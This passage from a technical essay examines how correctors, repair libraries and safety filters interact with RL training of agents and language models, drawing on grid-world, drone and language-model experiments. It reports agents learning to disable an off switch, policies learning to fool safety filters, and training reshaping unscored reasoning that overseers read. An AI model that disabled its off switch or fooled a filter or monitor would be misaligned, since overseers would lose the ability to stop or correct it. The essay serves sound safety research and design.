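- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that was executed there, after any modification.

$P_A$ does not appear in the equations for Q-learning or virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions, as long as training keeps executing every action in every state. Modifications in later steps affect the values that empirical Sarsa learns, but it picks the current action as if that action were certain to be executed.

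Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns to the start. If the policy always picks action 3, the software executes action 2 instead. As long as the policy sometimes picks something else, action 3 looks better than action 1. Once the policy always picks action 3, the value of action 3 drops to $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$, so action 1 looks better again.

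Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy algorithms respond to them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns from its own current policy but still ignores modifications.

### Whisky and the off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent walks to a goal, and a supervisor may permanently stop it on the way. The agent can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the software replaces 90% of the agent's choices with random moves, mostly away from the goal.

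| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the four behaves well in both worlds. An algorithm that ignores modifications leaves the off switch alone, but it also fails to account for the whisky's effect on it. Virtual Sarsa's choice in the off-switch world fluctuated in individual runs, which the paper attributes to a fixed learning rate. In another test, a supervisor judged the agent by simulating it, and the objectives again differed in how far the policy adapted to the oversight.

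In both worlds the modification lowers the reward, so an agent that takes the modification into account tries to avoid it. A repair library raises the reward, so the same objective that makes an agent disable its off switch gives a language model no incentive to avoid repair. If malformed text is easier to write, the objective gives the model an incentive to write text that needs repair.

An agent can avoid a modification by moving to a state where the modification is weaker, as it does by pressing the button, or by choosing actions that don't trigger it. Reward maximization gives the agent an incentive to do both, but empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive to do only the first. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned actions that fooled a trained filter. A policy could similarly learn to fool a rewriter or safety filter built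 from a language model whenever the changes lower its reward.

The developer can alter the outcome by changing which action the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the move the agent chose, instead of the random move that replaced it, the replacement becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works when the modification depends only on the policy's choice in the current state, but not when a supervisor reacts to how the policy would behave in other states.

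### What carries over to language models

Langlois and Everitt's proofs concern small tables of states and actions, so applying them to language models is an inference. If the update uses the raw tokens, the corrector is part of the environment. The update then follows the gradient of the reward after repair, as derived earlier. This is a form of reward maximization, so the policy adapts to whatever the corrector does. If the update uses the corrected tokens, the training code records the corrected text as the policy's own action. As with Q-learning, the policy should then learn to produce good text itself, and removing the corrector should do less harm.

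The claim that Q-learning ignores modifications is the weaker half of this comparison. It holds only if training executes every action, and a repair library never lets the malformed answer B through. Suppose Q-learning treats each complete answer as one action. It learns that the clean answer A is worth 1 and the wrong answer C is worth 0, while B keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the policy learns to write A. If it is 2, the policy keeps writing B, because the library turns every B into A and training never corrects the estimate. Substitution has a similar gap, since what happens to B there depends on the baseline.

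The comparison also has little relevance to single answers, because if the whole answer counts as one action, no later step follows and virtual and empirical Sarsa no longer differ. The difference matters for agents that make many tool calls, where a corrector may change the next call as well as the current one.

Policy-gradient training, which most language-model developers use, fits the theory least neatly. In an extra experiment, Langlois and Everitt's software preferred to execute whichever of three actions the policy considered least likely. The actions earned 1, 0 and −1:

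| Algorithm | Probability of choosing the best action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa | 1.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm | 0.51 | −0.54 |

Policies trained with evolution strategies learned to trick the software by favouring the worst action. REINFORCE did not do this, but it also behaved differently from the other methods, and the paper leaves the reason to future work. Part of the reason is probably that the software responds to the policy's probabilities instead of to a sampled action. The exact gradient, $\sum_a R(a)\, \nabla P_A(a \mid \pi)$, includes this response, but an ordinary policy-gradient update does not. Repaired scoring avoids the problem because a repair library reads only the sampled text. A mask does rescale the policy's probabilities, but keeping the mask in the update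 accounts for that.

The policy adapts to the corrector during training, before it is deployed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition the training process is usually an agent, but the finished policy is not, because nothing updates it any more. Removing the corrector before training therefore changes what the policy learns, while removing it afterwards leaves the same policy operating in conditions it was not trained for.

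Kenton and colleagues also redraw Langlois and Everitt's causal diagram, in which an arrow could suggest that the agent observes the modification before it acts. In the corrected diagram, the agent observes only the state, and the modification affects its policy through training. A language model is normally in the same position, since its input doesn't indicate whether its output will be repaired. Unlike a grid-world policy, though, a capable language model may write more carefully without further training if a developer states in the prompt that the parser is strict.

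### Which action a robot should learn from

Robotics has much more direct evidence, because engineers have long placed safety software between a learning controller and a machine. Krasowski and colleagues divide these safeguards into the types below. The last column, an analogy to text, is not from their paper.

| Safeguard | What it does to an unsafe action | Nearest counterpart for text |
|---|---|---|
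| Replacement | Executes a random safe action or a prepared fallback | A default answer |
| Projection | Executes the closest safe action | A minimal repair |
| Masking | Prevents the controller from choosing it | Constrained decoding |

After replacement or projection, the training code can store the action the controller chose with the reward that the executed action earned. It can also subtract a penalty for the correction from that reward. Alternatively, it can store the executed action, or both the penalized choice and the executed action as separate examples.

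Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated four-rotor drone, using five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Storing the chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough. This method even outperformed the average of controllers trained without a safeguard.

Storing the executed action helped with projection and hurt with replacement. The paper attributes this to replacement changing the action more, which makes the controller less likely to have chosen the result itself. The harm was most visible with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. The paper recommends storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. If this carries over to text, training on the output of a library that deletes one comma should be much safer than training on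 that of a rewriter that starts from scratch, which also fits the earlier calculations about importance weights.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the designer treats a projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For some algorithms that sample their actions and learn the value of states, every update is also identical, because the correct gradient in both cases uses the log-probability of the action the policy sampled, before correction. Treating the correction as part of the policy therefore does not by itself justify using the corrected action in the update. Their proof does not cover PPO.

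The two views do differ for controllers that always choose the same action in a given state. Such a controller improves by following the slope of a learned value function. When the safeguard belongs to the environment, a perfect value function is flat in the direction of the correction, because all unsafe actions corrected to the same safe action have the same value. In the drone illustration, the chosen action never reached the safe region in 50 updates. When the safeguard belongs to the policy, the slope vanishes when the training code differentiates through the projection. This vanishing slope did more damage in experiments, but with suitable remedies, making the safeguard part of the policy matched or beat making it part of the environment in a range of tasks.

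A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction restores the slope in the first design. This is a reason to scale repair penalties for text by how much the software changed the text, though edit distance is a poor measure of a change's importance when a single digit can change the answer.

### What happens when the safeguard is switched off

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not stop a controller from reaching the best performance possible within the safety limits, as long as the same filter checks every action both in training and after deployment. The equivalent for a text model is to run exactly the same repair code in the product as in training.

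Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also tested what happens when the filter goes. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure eight, with a filter that corrected any command that could lead to a violation of limits on position, speed and tilt. For some controllers the filter was active during training, and the reward included a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction. The maximum return was 250:

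| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controllers trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$ look almost the same with the filter on, but when it is removed, one is useless and the other loses nothing on average. A developer who tests only the complete system would not notice the difference. The setting that scored best with the filter, $\alpha = 1$, was among those that collapsed without it. Making the controller independent of the filter lowered the score by about 3 points out of 214.

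Some failures don't show in the average for $\alpha = 10$, which had a standard deviation of 50 without the filter and 14 with it. Every controller also broke the limits once the filter was removed, though less often with larger penalties, so a good return did not mean safe flight.

The controller's reliance on the filter may be only part of the reason for the collapse. The controller also had little experience outside the limits, because the filter kept the drone almost entirely within them during training and each episode began in a state from which the filter could do so. Once the drone drifts outside, one error can lead to the next. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, which call for different remedies. A penalty discourages needing correction, but the controller must train without the filter to learn to recover.

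The first row shows the opposite mismatch. A controller trained without the filter lost about 22 points when the team added it. Some loss was inevitable because the limits made it impossible to follow the whole path, but training with the filter recovered more than half of the loss. A controller trained without the filter may also keep pushing against the limits and being stopped, which makes the flight jerky. On a real drone with the filter on, the best filter-trained controller scored 316, one trained with only a penalty for breaking the limits scored 312, and the one trained with neither scored 264. Much of the benefit therefore did not require the filter during training.

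### Language models without their corrector

Several language-model experiments described earlier are relevant here, although they were designed to answer other questions. GopherCite is the most encouraging, because after brief supervised training on constrained samples, the model usually quoted exactly without the constraint. The theory would suggest this result for training that treats corrected text as the policy's own, and human raters had also filtered the examples.

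In Biagiola and colleagues' TypeScript experiment, training Gemma-2-2B for acceptance by the constraint lowered its unconstrained score. This suggests that the model came to depend on the constraint, but the flawed reward could also explain the drop. CLEANER and GrammarRL were tested with their correctors on, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from the model alone. In games, Huang and Ontañón's agents lost more than half their return on the largest map when the mask was removed.

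A change of harness can hurt agents most, because small error rates add up over many tool calls. Suppose that 2% of an agent's tool calls need repair, perhaps because it writes `Bash` for a tool named `bash`. Over 50 calls, the chance that at least one needs repair is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The training harness fixes the name silently, so the agent's success rate is unaffected, but a strict harness returns an error. An agent that saw such errors in training will usually correct the name, while one trained with a tolerant harness may never have seen them.

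A developer can guard against this by switching the repair off in a random share $p$ of training runs. For single answers, a right answer that needs repair then earns 1 when the repair is on and 0 when it is off, so its average reward is $1 - p$. On average this has the same effect as a repair penalty of $p$ on right answers, but it adds noise and doesn't penalize malformed wrong answers. Its main advantage is for agents, which also get practice dealing with errors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention robotics work that goes further by phasing out the filter during training.

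### Text that the software deletes before scoring

Some correctors remove text instead of fixing it. For example, when a model reasons at length before it answers, the software often deletes the reasoning and passes only the answer to the judge. Although the judge never scores the reasoning, training may still change it, depending on where it appeared in the output.

Suppose a model voices doubts about a source in half of its reasoning texts. After a doubt, its answer contains a caveat 80% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. The judge dislikes caveats and gives 0 to answers that have one and 1 to the rest. Doubtful reasoning then earns 0.2 on average, confident reasoning earns 0.9, and the overall average is 0.55. By the rule used for the JSON example, the logit of voicing a doubt changes by

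$$0.5 \times (0.2 - 0.55) = -0.175$$

and the logit of confident reasoning rises by the same amount. Training makes the model less likely to express doubt in a text that the judge never received. It does so because the reasoning influences the answer and the update covers its tokens.

Text deleted from the end, as in OpenAI's 2019 code, behaves differently because it cannot affect the score, so its updates cancel on average.

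Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update removes the reward's direct pressure on the reasoning. It also prevents the reward from improving how the model reasons, which is the main purpose of much reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The reasoning may still change, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to avoid caveats in its answers may start to avoid them in its reasoning as well.

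Baldo and colleagues' policies developed repeated patterns in reasoning that the reward model never scored. Training can therefore change unscored reasoning, but this result doesn't show how. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model with the same judge, including the reasoning tokens in the update for only one, and counting doubts in the reasoning throughout. If doubts declined in the copy trained without those tokens, the change would have to come through the shared parameters or from random drift. A third copy trained with random rewards would show how large the drift is. The answer matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check its behavior, because hiding that text from the judge does not keep training from changing it.

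### Measuring dependence directly

For repaired outputs, the drone experiment is a good model. A developer could start with an agent that makes a formatting error in perhaps one tool call in ten and train copies of it on the same tasks in five ways:

1. repaired scoring without a penalty;
2. repaired scoring with a penalty, at several sizes;
3. repaired scoring with the repair switched off in a fifth of the runs;
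4. raw scoring, where a malformed call ends the run with no reward;
5. substitution, with the corrected calls in the update.

The developer would then test each copy and the untrained agent on the same tasks with the training library, with a different repair library, and with a strict harness that returns errors. The developer would record the success rate, the share of calls that need repair, and how often the agent recovers after an error. Comparing each copy's share of calls that need repair with the untrained agent's would show whether training made the agent produce more faulty calls or only failed to correct the faults it already had. The recovery rate would distinguish dependence on the repair from lack of practice with errors, which the drone results could not do.

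Based on the calculations, the first copy should need repair about as often as the untrained agent, or more often if the reward favours short outputs. The second should improve as the penalty grows, and the drone results suggest that the improvement could be abrupt. The third should recover best from errors, because the fourth never continues after one. The fifth is the hardest to predict, because its treatment of malformed calls depends on the baseline. If the fifth copy needed few repairs under the strict harness but recovered badly from its remaining errors, that would support the comparison with Q-learning, in which a policy learns to act as if the corrector were absent and learns nothing about the errors that the corrector hid.
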